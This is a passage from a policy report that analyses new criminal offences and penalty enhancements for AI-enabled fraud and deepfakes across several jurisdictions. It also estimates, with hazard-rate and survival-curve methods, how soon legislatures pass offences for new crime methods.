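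Sexual deepfake laws are more likely to survive constitutional challenges, though they could still be struck down. By the end of 2019, the highest courts of Vermont and Illinois had upheld laws against sharing genuine intimate images, largely because those laws protect privacy. A forgery reveals no private fact, so prosecutors may have to rely more on the harm to the victim's reputation and dignity. The federal Act's exclusion of matters of public concern should help prosecutors.

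In the United States, a legislature that acted on election deepfakes as quickly as Texas could pass a law that no prosecutor can use. Other countries face less of this risk, and Canada's defence for parody deals with the problem that Kohls raised. A fraud offence would also carry less risk in the United States, because courts there have long accepted that the state may punish people who lie to get money.

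## Fraud committed with AI: offences enacted and proposed

Criminals have used cloned voices to steal money since at least 2019. The earliest laws on the subject made existing crimes more serious. In May 2023, Taiwan set a heavier sentence for fraudsters who use fake images or sounds of other people. In April 2025, New Jersey created what appears to be the first separate crime that clearly covers such frauds. Two bills were before the US Congress in mid-2026, but only one would create a new fraud offence. Nearly all the conduct these laws and bills cover was already criminal.

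### The first reported cases

According to press reports, the head of a British energy firm took a phone call in March 2019 from someone who sounded like the chief executive of its German parent company. At the caller's request, he sent about €220,000 to an account in Hungary. The firm's insurer concluded that criminals had imitated the voice with AI software.

In a much larger case in Hong Kong in early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup reportedly transferred about HK$200 million (roughly $25 million) after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues. The police classified the case as obtaining property by deception, a technology-neutral offence.

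The 2019 case is the better starting point for measuring a lag because newspapers reported it as a new method at the time. It may not have been the first. A victim who never suspects that a voice is synthetic will report an ordinary impersonation, so police could have recorded earlier cases that way.

For the same reason, nobody has a good count of AI frauds today. The findings in a Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act*, put American losses to telephone and text-message scams at more than $1.4 billion in 2024, but that figure doesn't separate scams that used AI from those that didn't.

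### Heavier sentences in Taiwan and Peru

Taiwan's legislature acted four years after the energy firm's loss, unanimously passing an amendment to the criminal code on 16 May 2023 (Taipei Times, 2023). Article 339-4 already set a sentence of one to seven years for some kinds of fraud, such as posing as an official, acting in a group of three or more, or spreading lies to the public over the internet. The new clause, in the translation published in the Ministry of Justice's *Criminal Code of the Republic of China* (2023), adds fraud committed by "using computer synthesis or other technological methods" to produce images or sounds of others. Officials argued that such fakes do more harm to society because they spread easily and are hard to tell from the real thing.

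The clause may often make no difference to the sentence, because fraudsters who clone a voice were already liable to one to seven years if they acted in a group of three or more. In a judgment published by Taiwan's Judicial Yuan, the court noted that the clause had taken effect on 2 June 2023, after the crime, but that this did not affect the defendants because they were guilty of attempted fraud by three or more people.

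Taiwan's aggravated fraud clause belongs with the penalty enhancements because, like the American crime of aggravated identity theft, it depends on another crime, here ordinary fraud. Taiwanese lawyers could still reasonably describe it as a separate offence. Hsu Heng-da (許恒達, 2026), in *重新省思詐欺犯罪的加重處罰規範*, a reconsideration of Taiwan's heavier penalties for fraud, argues that the aggravating factors are elements of the crime that make the act itself more wrongful.

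China considered the same problem a few weeks later and saw no need for a new crime. A spokesman for its legislature said in June 2023 that the country's criminal law and its law on telecom and online fraud already gave "ample support" for action against face-swapping scams, according to Global Times' *China's legislature to enhance law enforcement against 'deepfake' scam* (2023).

Peru went further than Taiwan with *Ley 32314*, published on 29 April 2025. The law sets a sentence of four to eight years for fraud in which the offender uses AI "or analogous technologies" to manipulate someone else's voice, image or movements and causes the victim a financial loss. It also lets judges add up to a third to the maximum sentence for any offence in Peru's computer crime law if the offender used AI.

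The same law made the use of AI an aggravating circumstance for crimes in general, through two clauses. One covers "improper use" of AI, and the other covers any use of it to carry out the crime. Read literally, the second clause would apply to a fraudster who had a chatbot edit the letter used in the fraud.

Sanguineti (2025), in *Criminalidad en tiempos de ChatGPT*, defends the Peruvian law on the condition that judges read it much more narrowly than it is written. He would apply the heavier penalty only if AI contributed substantially to the crime, increased the danger beyond what existing law reflects, and made the crime harder to prove. These limits are sensible, but the legislature did not include them in the law. He also traces the law to a bill whose only specific target was fraud, to which Congress later added child pornography, defamation and copyright.

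### New crimes in New Hampshire, New Jersey and Pennsylvania

New Hampshire has the earliest American statute covered here with both "fraudulent" and "deepfakes" in its title. LegiPlex's *New Hampshire House Bill HB1432* (2024) dates the bill's introduction to 6 December 2023 and its enactment to 26 July 2024. The fake Biden robocall reached New Hampshire voters in January 2024, so it cannot have prompted the bill, though it may have helped it pass.

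*Fraudulent Use of Deepfakes* (2024), in the New Hampshire Revised Statutes, took effect on 1 January 2025. It punishes anyone who knowingly creates, distributes or presents a deepfake of an identifiable person for the purpose of embarrassing, harassing, entrapping, defaming, extorting or "otherwise causing any financial ...".

The last three words exclude most cloned-voice scams. A swindler who imitates a young woman to get money from her father intends to harm the father, but the "identifiable person" is the daughter. The offence would cover a thief who imitated a bank's customer to empty that customer's account. This AI-specific offence therefore covers some frauds but mainly protects the person imitated, much as identity theft laws do.

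New Jersey's law does cover the father. The governor approved the New Jersey Legislature's *P.L. 2025, Chapter 40* (2025) on 2 April 2025, more than nine months after an Assembly committee had amended the bill. The law criminalises making deceptive recordings or images in order to attempt or further "any crime or offense", or knowing that someone else will use them that way. Its examples of such crimes include those in the state code's chapters on theft and on forgery and fraud. The maximum sentence is five years, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025).

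New Jersey's offence applies earlier than ordinary fraud. A swindler commits it when he makes the recording, before he telephones anyone. A technician also commits it if he clones a voice for a gang, knowing how the gang will use it. Canada's identity theft law of 2009 similarly extended the criminal law to people who had only gathered someone's details. New Jersey's offence covers more than fraud, but on these dates it is the first AI-specific offence that plainly includes the typical AI fraud.

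Pennsylvania's *Act 35*, approved on 7 July 2025, created an offence closer to traditional fraud. A person commits "digital forgery" by creating and distributing a forged digital likeness as genuine "with intent to defraud or injure anyone", so the intended victim need not be the person imitated. The basic offence is a misdemeanour, but it becomes a felony if it is part of a scheme to defraud, coerce or steal.

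The Pennsylvania offence has three notable limits:

- The likeness must be of an "actual and identifiable individual", so an invented face does not count.
- It must be likely to deceive a reasonable person.
- Developers and providers of the technology are exempt.

*Forged Faces, Real Liability* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, gives 5 September 2025 as the date the Act took effect. It also describes a Washington State deepfake law that took effect that year.

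### Italy's Law 132

Italy's Law 132 of 23 September 2025 added a general aggravating circumstance and a new deepfake offence, and raised the penalties for particular crimes (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025). It took effect on 10 October 2025.

The aggravating circumstance can apply to almost any crime, but prosecutors must show both that the offender used AI and that the AI system was an "insidious means", hindered public or private defence, or made the consequences worse. It increases the penalty by up to one third, as Picotti explains in *I contenuti penali della legge sull'intelligenza artificiale*.

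Picotti doubts that the first of those conditions adds much in a fraud case. Italy's ordinary fraud offence already requires "artifices and tricks", and a cloned voice is insidious because it is a trick. A court might decide that the ordinary offence already punishes the deceit. Prosecutors would then have to show instead that AI had obstructed the victim's defences or increased the loss.

The deepfake offence, article 612-quater of the penal code, carries one to five years in prison. It punishes anyone who causes "unjust harm" to a person by passing on, publishing or otherwise spreading images, video or voices without that person's consent. The material must have been falsified or altered with AI and be able to deceive people about whether it is genuine. In most cases the victim must file a complaint before prosecutors can act.

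Italian scholars disagree about whom this offence protects, which affects whether it covers fraud. According to Picotti, the first commentators thought it protected the imitated person's interests, such as reputation and privacy. He thinks it protects a new right, held by anyone who receives the fake, not to be deceived or manipulated by AI. He would also count more than financial loss as "harm". On his reading, a father who sends money after hearing a clone of his daughter's voice could be the victim. Even then, a court would have to accept that playing the voice to one listener amounts to passing it on or spreading it.

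Italy also set a sentence of two to seven years for market manipulation by means of AI. This is related to fraud because it covers misleading investors, but it too is a penalty enhancement. The law also required the government to draft offences for failing to take safety measures with AI systems, where the failure endangers life, safety or the security of the state. An offence based on those dangers would not cover ordinary fraud. The government sent the Senate a draft decree on criminal and civil liability in June 2026 (Senato della Repubblica, 2026).

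The table sets out the main laws, with lags counted from the 2019 energy-firm case.

| Jurisdiction | Law passed or published | Type | Does it cover a scam on the imitated person's relative? | Years from 2019 case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | May 2023 | Penalty enhancement | Yes | 4 |
| New Hampshire | July 2024 | New offence | Not usually | 5 |
| New Jersey | April 2025 | New offence | Yes | 6 |
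| Peru | April 2025 | Penalty enhancement | Yes | 6 |
| Pennsylvania | July 2025 | New offence | Yes | 6 |
| Italy | September 2025 | New offence | Disputed | 6.5 |
| Italy | September 2025 | Penalty enhancement | Yes, if an extra condition is met | 6.5 |

The first-adopter lag is therefore about six years if the offence must cover the typical scam, and five if New Hampshire's narrower crime is enough. It is four if Taiwan's enhancement counts as an offence.

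### Two federal bills

Representatives Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn introduced the *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* (2025), H.R. 6306, on 25 November 2025. The bill would set separate penalties for mail fraud, wire fraud, bank fraud and money laundering committed "with the assistance of artificial intelligence". An earlier version, described in BABL AI's *U.S. House Introduces AI Fraud Deterrence Act to Combat AI-Driven Financial Crimes*, also went to the House Judiciary Committee.

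*New legislation targets scammers that use AI to deceive* (2025), an article on Lieu's website, reports that the bill would raise the maximum fines and prison terms. The bill would raise the fines, but its maximum prison terms for AI-assisted fraud, 20 years for wire fraud and 30 for bank fraud, are the same as the existing maximums for those crimes without AI.

The bill might even help the defendant in one situation. Wire fraud that affects a bank already carries up to 30 years in prison. The bill would set a maximum of 20 years for wire fraud committed with AI, without specifying which limit applies when AI is used in a fraud that affects a bank. A defendant who used a deepfake against a bank could argue for the lower one. The drafters presumably did not intend this, and a committee could easily fix it.

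H.R. 6306 would also amend the crime of impersonating a federal official to expressly include impersonation "with the use of artificial intelligence". The bill's findings cite two incidents from 2025. In May, hackers imitated the voice of Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, in calls and messages to senators, governors and business leaders. In July, someone imitated Secretary of State Marco Rubio in calls to three foreign ministers, a member of Congress and a governor, apparently to get sensitive information and access to accounts. Neither finding mentions stolen money, so the incidents support the impersonation clause better than the fraud clauses. The impersonation clause would not create a new crime either, because impersonating a federal official by any means is already an offence.

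The *AI Fraud Accountability Act of 2026*, S. 3982, would make it a crime to pose as someone "in a digital impersonation, with intent to defraud", with a maximum sentence of three years. Senators Tim Sheehy and Lisa Blunt Rochester introduced it on 4 March 2026, and Congressman Vern Buchanan's office announced a House companion, H.R. 7786. The bill would also punish threats to commit the offence, provide for forfeiture of the proceeds, apply to offenders abroad and let the FTC bring civil cases.

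S. 3982 defines a digital impersonation as a visual or audio depiction, made with AI or other technology, that a reasonable person could not distinguish from a real one. Much of the wording matches the definition of a digital forgery in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but the bill adds depictions of an "imaginary individual", so it would cover a romance scammer who invented a woman and generated her face.

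The bill's supporters include Microsoft, the Bank Policy Institute, the Center for AI Safety and AARP, which represents older Americans, according to Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester's office. Neither bill had moved far by the summer of 2026. In July, PolicySoup's *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* (2025) still showed H.R. 6306 in committee, and in August, PolicyRisk's *AI Fraud Accountability Act of 2026* (2026) still listed S. 3982 as introduced.

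### One telephone call under two federal laws

Suppose a man in Ohio clones a student's voice from a video she posted. He telephones her father in Michigan and uses the cloned voice to say that she has been arrested and needs $8,000 for bail. The father transfers the money.

Under the wire fraud statute, prosecutors would have to prove that the man devised a scheme to get money by false pretences, and that he sent sounds across a state line by wire to carry it out. Both are straightforward to prove. How he produced the voice makes no legal difference. The crime was complete once he made the call, and he faces up to 20 years in prison.

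Under S. 3982, they would have to prove four things:

1. He communicated across a state line or national border.
2. He used a digital impersonation, meaning that software produced the voice and a reasonable listener could not have told it from the daughter's.
3. He posed as the daughter and meant the father to believe it.
4. He intended to defraud someone of money, a document or another thing of value.

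The second element is new and could be difficult to prove. Few people record calls from their children, so the jury might have to judge the quality of the imitation from the father's memory or from files on the man's computer. Even with this extra proof, the maximum sentence would be three years.

Changing the facts shows how little the bill would add.

| Change to the facts | Wire fraud | S. 3982 |
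|---|---|---|
| The father becomes suspicious and does not pay | Yes | Yes |
| The voice belongs to an invented lawyer | Yes | Yes |
| The clone is crude, but the father is fooled | Yes | No |
| A human mimic makes the call, without software | Yes | No |
| Police arrest the man after he clones the voice but before he calls | Perhaps, as an attempt | No |
| The man wants a confidential document with no commercial value | Probably not | Yes |

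S. 3982 has an advantage only in the last row, because it would also cover a "paper" or "document". The wire fraud statute protects money and property, and the OpenSea case showed that confidential information does not always qualify as property. The bill might therefore apply to someone who imitated a cabinet secretary to obtain a sensitive file, although the crime of impersonating a federal official might already cover that.

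Prosecutors could also charge the Ohio man with aggravated identity theft, an existing offence that adds a fixed two years to a sentence. If he used the daughter's name, he used a means of identification, and the federal definition of that term also lists voice prints. The Supreme Court's limit on the offence in *Dubin* would not bar this charge, because the lie was about who was calling.

### Does AI fraud need its own offence?

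Supporters of the federal bills argue that fraud law has fallen behind. Biometric Update's *Congress moves to confront the rise of deepfake fraud* describes a growing concern in Washington that traditional statutes no longer match the speed, sophistication and reach of AI scams. But a faster, more convincing scam is still fraud. Brenner made the same argument against special laws for internet swindlers. The findings in H.R. 6306 cite no prosecution that failed because the deception was AI-generated.

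Some officials who welcomed the new laws made a more modest claim. Dave Sunday, Pennsylvania's attorney general, said the digital forgery law "adds another tool to our chest", according to Pennsylvania Senate Republicans' *Pennycuick Bill Targeting Rise of Deepfake Scams Signed into Law* (2025). An extra charge can help a prosecutor, for instance in plea bargaining, but that is true of almost any new crime.

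The need to punish failed attempts is a weak reason for a new offence in the United States, because mail and wire fraud have never required the victim to lose anything. The case for punishing preparation is stronger. Someone who has cloned a voice but not yet used it may not have done enough to be guilty of attempted fraud, but New Jersey's law covers him. This gap is probably small, because the police seldom find a swindler before he has called anyone.

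A person who sells cloning software to a gang, knowing its plans, may be guilty as an accomplice, but a company that sells the same software to everyone and suspects that some customers are criminals probably is not. The new laws do little about such companies. Pennsylvania exempts developers outright, and S. 3982 has no offence of supplying a tool. Britain's law on nudification apps shows that a legislature can write a supply offence for AI tools. But closing this gap does not require an AI-specific offence, because Britain's Fraud Act already punishes people who make or supply articles for use in fraud, without naming any technology.

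**Invented people** fall outside identity theft laws that require a real victim, and outside the New Hampshire and Pennsylvania offences. Fraud law still covers lies about people who do not exist, as it did when swindlers used false names before they could generate faces.

Judging by its title, H.R. 6306 aims to deter fraud committed with AI. Hsu, writing about Taiwan, argues that harsher sentences need a justification beyond the wish to be harsh. He prefers the German approach, in which the code lists examples of especially serious cases and the judge decides whether the case at hand deserves the heavier sentence, so a judge could disregard trivial uses of AI. Picotti objects more broadly to Italy's reliance on new crimes and longer sentences, which he thinks should be a last resort.

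Longer sentences also deter only people who expect to be caught. A caller who works abroad and hides his number may not care whether the maximum is three years or twenty. The most useful part of S. 3982 may therefore be its section on foreign police. It would have the FTC identify the ten countries from which most of these frauds originate and allow it to make enforcement agreements with them. Congress could do that for every kind of telephone fraud without creating a new crime.

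## What the cases give as a base rate

Across nine new methods of crime, the median time from the first recorded case to the first dedicated offence in any jurisdiction studied was six years. Congress has been slower and less predictable. Based on these nine cases, it has about a 40% chance of naming a new method within ten years, but the sample is so small that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 67%. After the first law, American states have tended to follow within a few years, while countries around the world have taken decades.

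### The outside view

People asked when a bill will pass usually think about its sponsors, its opponents and the next hearing. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) called this the internal approach and expected it to underestimate how long things take. A building is finished on time only if there are no strikes, late deliveries or storms. Each of these is unlikely, but the chance that at least one will happen may be large. A bill faces a similar series of obstacles. Kahneman and Tversky recommended an "external approach", now called the outside view, which bases the forecast on how long such projects usually take and leaves aside the ways in which this one might fail.

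The hard part of setting a base rate is deciding which cases are similar enough to count. *Base Rates and Reference Classes*, a forecasting guide, gives two estimates of the chance that President Biden would complete his term, about 92% from the record of earlier presidents and about 85% from death rates for a man of 78. Kahneman and Tversky point out that a broad class contains more cases, but they may be too different from the one at hand. New methods of deception and intrusion are a narrow class, so the lags are comparable but few.

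| Case | Technology available | First recorded crime or complaint | First dedicated offence | US federal offence | Years from first record to first offence | Years from first record to federal offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail fraud | 1775 | 1866 | 1872 (US) | 1872 | 6 | 6 |
| Telegraph fraud | 1844 | Not known | By 1860 (Kentucky) | 1952 | Not known | Not known |
| Computer intrusion | 1951 | 1966 | 1973 (Sweden) | 1984 | 7 | 18 |
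| Identity theft | No clear date | 1992 | 1996 (Arizona) | 1998 | 4 | 6 |
| Crypto fraud | 2009 | 2011 | 2022 (Brazil) | None yet | 11 | Over 15 (censored) |
| Deepfakes outside fraud | 2017 | 2017 | 2019 (Texas) | 2025 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| AI fraud | No clear date | 2019 | 2025 (New Jersey) | None yet | 6 | Over 7.7 (censored) |

The computer's starting year is that of the UNIVAC I, an early commercial machine. The telephone and radio have no rows of their own because the 1952 Act of Congress that named them also covered the telegraph, and separate rows would count that Act three times.

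The "first record" column mixes different kinds of record. For computers it is a prosecution, for identity theft a credit bureau's count of inquiries, and for mail fraud a letter from a Post Office lawyer about swindles that were already common. The mail and identity theft lags are therefore probably too short.

### Which pair of events varies least

The next table compares five ways of measuring the lag. If some cases are censored, the median depends on when their laws eventually pass, so the table gives the lowest and highest values it could take.

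| Clock starts at | Clock stops at | Cases | Median years | Range in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology available | First offence anywhere | 5 | 16 | 1.5 to 97 |
| Technology available | Federal offence | 5, one censored | 33 to 97 | 7.5 to at least 108 |
| First record | First offence anywhere | 6 | 6 | 1.5 to 11 |
| First record | Federal offence | 6, two censored | 8 to 13 | 6 to at least 18 |
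| First federal bill | Federal offence | 5 | 2 | 1 to 7 |

The lag from first federal bill to federal law varies least across the cases. For deepfakes, it began in December 2018, when Senator Ben Sasse introduced a bill against malicious deepfakes. But this measure includes only subjects on which Congress eventually legislated, and a forecaster cannot use it until someone has introduced a bill.

Of the other pairs, the time from first record to first offence anywhere varies least. It also depends little on disputed classifications. The median falls only from 6 years to 5.5 if we count Japan's market-abuse law as the first crypto offence and New Hampshire's narrower deepfake law as the first AI fraud offence.

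Measuring the lag from when a technology became available is almost useless for setting a base rate. Americans had a post office for nearly a century before its solicitor complained about mail swindles, whereas people misused deepfakes as soon as the tools existed.

### Hazard rates

A hazard rate is the chance that a jurisdiction without a law will pass one in a given year. Unlike a median, it makes full use of censored cases, because every year without a law counts as evidence. Berry and Berry (1990) brought this approach to the study of American state laws in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*. They called the states that could still adopt a policy the "risk set", which a state leaves once it passes the law.

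The simplest estimate is the number of laws passed divided by the total years at risk. Congress passed a law in four cases, 6, 18, 6 and 7.5 years after the first record. In two other cases, it has yet to pass one after 15 and 7.7 years.

- Years at risk: 6 + 18 + 6 + 7.5 + 15 + 7.7 = 60.2
- Hazard rate: 4 ÷ 60.2 = 0.066, or about 6.6% a year

If we dropped the censored cases, the rate would be 4 ÷ 37.5, or 10.7% a year, which would make Congress look much quicker than it has been.

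This forecast assumes that the hazard stays constant, so the chance that there is still no law shrinks by the same proportion each year. The chance that a law has passed within h years is then 1 − exp(−hazard × h). Over five years, this is 28%. Over ten years, hazard × h is 0.66, so the chance is about 49%.

Four laws are too few for a precise estimate. If laws arrive at random at a constant rate, a count of four gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.09 to 10.24 for the expected count. Dividing by 60.2 years gives hazards of 1.8% and 17% a year, so the chance of a law within ten years could be as low as 17% or as high as 82%.

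All six cases led to a law somewhere that made the fraud a specific offence, and the waits for the first such law add up to 35.5 years. The hazard is 6 ÷ 35.5, or 16.9% a year. At that rate, the chance of a first law is 57% within five years (range 27% to 84%) and 82% within ten (46% to 97%).

*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives another formula for sparse data. Under it, if S events have occurred in T years, the chance of none in the next t years is (1 + t/T) to the power −(S + 1). For Congress over ten years, this is (1 + 10/60.2) to the power −5, or 46%, which leaves a 54% chance of a law. This is slightly higher than the 49% estimate because the formula adds one imaginary event to the record.

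That addition matters most when nothing has happened yet. Under Sevilla and Erdil's rule, fifteen years without a federal crypto fraud offence would imply a 25% chance of one in the next five. They warn that the rule is a poor guide when there is good reason to expect a long wait. Since general fraud law already covers most crypto fraud, 25% is probably too high. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* makes a similar criticism of the original rule, which gives an unprecedented event a 50% chance in the first period.

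### The survival curve

The Kaplan-Meier curve shows the share of cases still without a law, recalculated each time a law passes. It does not require a constant hazard. A censored case counts as at risk until observation ends, then drops out without being counted as one where a law passed.

| Years since first record | Cases still at risk | Laws passed | Share still without a law |
|---|---|---|---|
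| 6 | 6 | 2 (mail fraud, identity theft) | 4/6 = 67% |
| 7.5 | 4 | 1 (deepfakes) | 67% × 3/4 = 50% |
| 18 | 1 | 1 (computer intrusion) | 50% × 0/1 = 0% |

AI fraud leaves the sample at 7.7 years and crypto fraud at 15, so computer intrusion is the only case left at 18 years. The curve then falls from 50% to zero because of one law, which doesn't show that Congress always acts within 18 years.

The curve gives a 50% chance of a law within ten years, close to the 49% from the constant hazard. The 50% is three cases out of six, because no case drops out before 7.5 years. With so few cases, the 95% range is 12% to 88%.

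The two methods disagree at five years. The constant hazard gives a 28% chance of a federal law by then, but Congress passed none of these laws within five years of the first record. It passed three between 6 and 7.5 years after the first record, and only one more after that. A constant hazard assumes the same chance every year until a law passes, so it probably overstates the chance of a federal law in the early years.

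### Three less famous cases

Credit card fraud, phishing and caller-ID spoofing are a modest test of whether relying on well-known cases distorts the results.

**Credit card fraud.** Diners Club introduced its charge card in 1950. California had a credit card offence by 1963, when a state appeals court applied it. In October 1970, Congress made it a federal crime to use stolen or counterfeit cards to obtain goods or services worth $5,000 or more. The lag was at most 13 years for California and at most 20 years for Congress, counted from the card's introduction because there is no clear date for the first fraud.

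**Phishing** means tricking people online into revealing passwords or other personal details. The word was in use by 1996, when the targets were customers of the internet provider AOL. The first offence came 9 years later, in 2005, when Virginia made it a felony to use a computer to obtain identifying information by deception. Senators proposed a federal offence in 2004 and 2005, but Congress has not passed one after 30 years, so the federal lag is censored (we know only that it is longer than 30 years).

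**Caller-ID spoofing** means making a false number appear on the recipient's telephone. A commercial spoofing service opened in the United States in 2004. Florida had made spoofing an offence by 2008, and Congress passed the Truth in Caller ID Act in December 2010. The Act bans spoofing with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value, and sets criminal fines. The lags are at most 4 years for Florida and 6 years for Congress.

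With these cases included, there are nine first offences in 61.5 years at risk, and six federal offences in 116.2.

| Estimate | Six cases | Nine cases |
|---|---|---|
| Median lag to first offence anywhere | 6 years | 6 years |
| First offence anywhere within 5 years | 57% (27% to 84%) | 52% (28% to 75%) |
| First offence anywhere within 10 years | 82% (46% to 97%) | 77% (49% to 94%) |
| Federal offence within 5 years | 28% (9% to 57%) | 23% (9% to 43%) |
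| Federal offence within 10 years | 49% (17% to 82%) | 40% (17% to 67%) |

The estimates for the first offence barely change, but the federal ones fall, mainly because of phishing. The survival curve changes more. Congress has now acted in only four of the nine cases by 7.5 years, so the share without a law is still 56%. That share first falls below half at 18 years, when it drops to 37%. It drops to 19% with the credit card law at 20 years and stays there because Congress has still not passed a phishing law. The median federal lag is unreliable, since adding only three cases raises it from 7.5 years to 18.

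This test removes only part of the bias, because all three methods did get their own offence somewhere. If there were one method that no legislature ever named for every method that got a law, the chance of a first offence within ten years would fall from 77% to about 38%. The estimates are more reliable for a method that legislators are already discussing than for one chosen at random.

### How laws spread among American states

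The number of states with computer crime laws probably reached 25 in 1984, about six years after Florida passed the first. The Library Systems Newsletter counted 23 in June 1984. *Criminal Law—Connecticut Adopts Comprehensive Computer Crime Legislation* (Allred, 1985) listed 28 states and the District of Columbia. The newsletter's count may be slightly low, because it omits North Dakota and Wyoming, and Allred cites 1983 editions of both states' codes.

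States adopted computer crime laws quickly by the standards of state policy. About 10% of the states that had not yet passed one did so each year until June 1984, and about 40% a year from then until 1990. Berry and Berry followed lottery adoption in 48 states from 1964, when New Hampshire created the first modern state lottery, until 1986. Each observation was one state in one year, and only 3% of the observations were adoptions. *State Policy Innovativeness Revisited* (Boehmke and Skinner, 2012) divided adoptions by opportunities to adopt for 137 policies of all kinds, and found an average rate of 4.6% a year for 1959 to 2009.

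Berry and Berry's theory may explain the difference. They took from earlier research the idea that innovation depends on motivation, obstacles and the resources to overcome them. Lotteries faced religious opposition, and states with more fundamentalists were less likely to adopt one. Hollinger and Lanza-Kaduce found that computer crime laws had no organised opponents.

They also found little involvement by interest groups, but Connecticut was an exception. A bill there died in committee in 1980 because most legislators suspected the problem was insignificant. According to Allred, businesses then began to complain and lobby. A committee whose members included IBM and General Electric helped draft a new bill, which the governor signed in May 1984.

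Identity theft laws are the clearest example of why assuming a constant hazard is misleading. The table gives the number of new laws each year divided by the number of states that still had none when the year began.

| Year | States without a law at the start | Laws passed | Share adopting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 49 | 2 | 4% |
| 1998 | 47 | 5 | 11% |
| 1999 | 42 | 22 | 52% |
| 2000 | 20 | 9 | 45% |
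| 2001 | 11 | 5 | 45% |

States passed 43 laws in 169 state-years, an average of 25% a year, but the rate was not near that average in any of the five years. A forecaster who had only the 1997 figure would have expected the laws to take well over a decade to reach half of the states, but they took only two more years.

### How laws spread among countries

The Council of Europe counts show the opposite pattern, a rate that rose and then collapsed. Of the 193 UN members, 70 had most of the relevant cybercrime offences in January 2013, so 123 did not. By January 2023 the Council of Europe counted 130 with them and 63 without. If the hazard is constant, the share of countries still without the laws is exp(−hazard × years). The hazard is therefore the natural logarithm of the starting number divided by the final number, divided by the years elapsed:

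- January 2013 to January 2023: ln(123 ÷ 63) ÷ 10 = 0.669 ÷ 10 = 6.7% a year
- January 2023 to December 2025: ln(63 ÷ 59) ÷ 3 = 0.066 ÷ 3 = 2.2% a year

The ten-year average hides a large change in the rate. The same calculation gives 4.1% a year from 2013 to 2018, 6.7% from then until February 2020, and 11.1% from then until January 2023. A forecaster who assumed in January 2023 that 6.7% would continue would have expected about eleven more countries by the end of 2025, but there were four.

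Countries differ in how likely they are to act, and this alone would eventually lower the rate. The willing and able ones act first, so the countries left in the risk set are increasingly the slow ones. Of the 59 left at the end of 2025, 21 were in Asia and 20 in Africa. Boehmke and Skinner discuss an extreme case, in which some states are "immune" and will never adopt a policy. Counting them as at risk makes the rate for the others look too low.

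But differences between countries cannot explain why the rate nearly tripled before 2023. Outside help with drafting, pressure to join the Convention and reclassification by the Council could all have contributed, but their effects cannot be separated using the counts alone.

### Copying and shared causes

The uncertainty ranges above assume that the cases are independent, but legislatures copy one another. Allred reports that most states with computer crime laws had modelled them on federal bills that Congress never enacted, though he names only eleven of the 28. Connecticut's law closely followed Delaware's. Eleven legislatures adapting the same bill provide much less evidence about how long it takes to invent an offence than eleven working independently.

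States may also act at the same time without copying each other, because they react to the same events. Berry and Berry found that a state was more likely to adopt a lottery if more of its neighbours had one, even after accounting for the state's finances and politics. But lotteries are a special case, since people can cross a border to buy tickets and a state without a lottery loses money. Boehmke and Skinner found that states tended to be innovative in the same years as their neighbours, but this effect disappeared once they allowed for influences common to all states in each two-year period. They suggest that shared influences such as national economic conditions or federal incentives may matter more than copying between neighbours.

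The nine cases also overlap, since deepfakes and AI fraud involve the same technology and phishing is often a step towards identity theft. If the six federal laws are only as informative as four independent ones, the range for the ten-year chance widens from 17%–67% to 13%–73%.

### Have lags become shorter?

The lags to the first offence show no clear trend. The median is 7 years for the five methods that started before 2000 and 5 years for the four that started from 2000 on. The two longest lags since 1990 were for phishing and crypto fraud, so the quick response to deepfakes was not part of a steady acceleration.

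Even the small difference may not be real, because a method first recorded in 2019 cannot yet have a completed lag of more than about eight years, and recent methods that no legislature has named are unlikely to appear on any list.

Boehmke and Skinner show how much censoring can distort a trend. An older index of innovation treated states that had not adopted a policy as if they had tied with the last adopter. On that index, states became less innovative after 1958, with the average score falling from 0.37 to 0.28. The hazard method showed a modest rise over half a century, from 4.2% to 4.6% a year, though the rate repeatedly doubled and halved along the way. Their policies are a convenience sample that excludes two with fewer than ten adoptions, so the figures describe policies that spread at least somewhat.

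### How well the cases predict one another

One way to test a base rate is to leave out each case in turn and predict its lag from the others. For the first offence anywhere, the prediction is the median of the other eight lags.

| Case left out | Predicted years | Actual years | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail fraud | 6.5 | 6 | 0.5 |
| AI fraud | 6.5 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Computer intrusion | 6 | 7 | 1 |
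| Identity theft | 6.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Caller-ID spoofing | 6.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Phishing | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Crypto fraud | 6 | 11 | 5 |
| Deepfakes outside fraud | 6.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Credit card fraud | 6 | 13 | 7 |

The average error is 3 years, about half a typical lag. A forecaster can therefore estimate whether a lag will last years or decades, but can't pick a particular year. Differences in legal coverage partly explain the largest errors, since existing law mostly covered crypto fraud but left a clear gap for deepfakes. A forecaster could adjust for such differences, but Kahneman and Tversky advise staying close to the class average when outcomes are hard to predict.

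Federal lags are much harder to predict. When the median lag for each case is predicted from the hazard in the other eight, the predictions for the six completed cases are off by about 8 years on average. The prediction for phishing is 10 years, but Congress has already taken more than 30. The estimated chance of a federal law within ten years varies less, from 36% to 50% depending on which case is left out.

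## Forecasts for AI-specific fraud offences

Congress has about a 24% chance of putting AI into a federal fraud statute by the end of 2028, and about a 40% chance by the end of 2030. About 14 American states will probably have such a law by the end of 2028, and about four G20 countries by the end of 2030. These are this report's own forecasts, made in early December 2026 by adjusting historical rates for current conditions. The size of each adjustment is a judgement, so a reader who disagrees with one can change it and recalculate the forecast.

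### What would count

Nobody could settle a bet on "when the law will catch up with AI fraud", so the forecasts answer three narrower questions:

- Will a US federal statute name AI or synthetic media in a fraud offence or penalty enhancement by the end of 2027, 2028 or 2030?
- How many of the 50 states will have such a law at the end of 2028?
- How many of the 19 countries in the G20, a group of large economies, will have one in their national law at the end of 2030?

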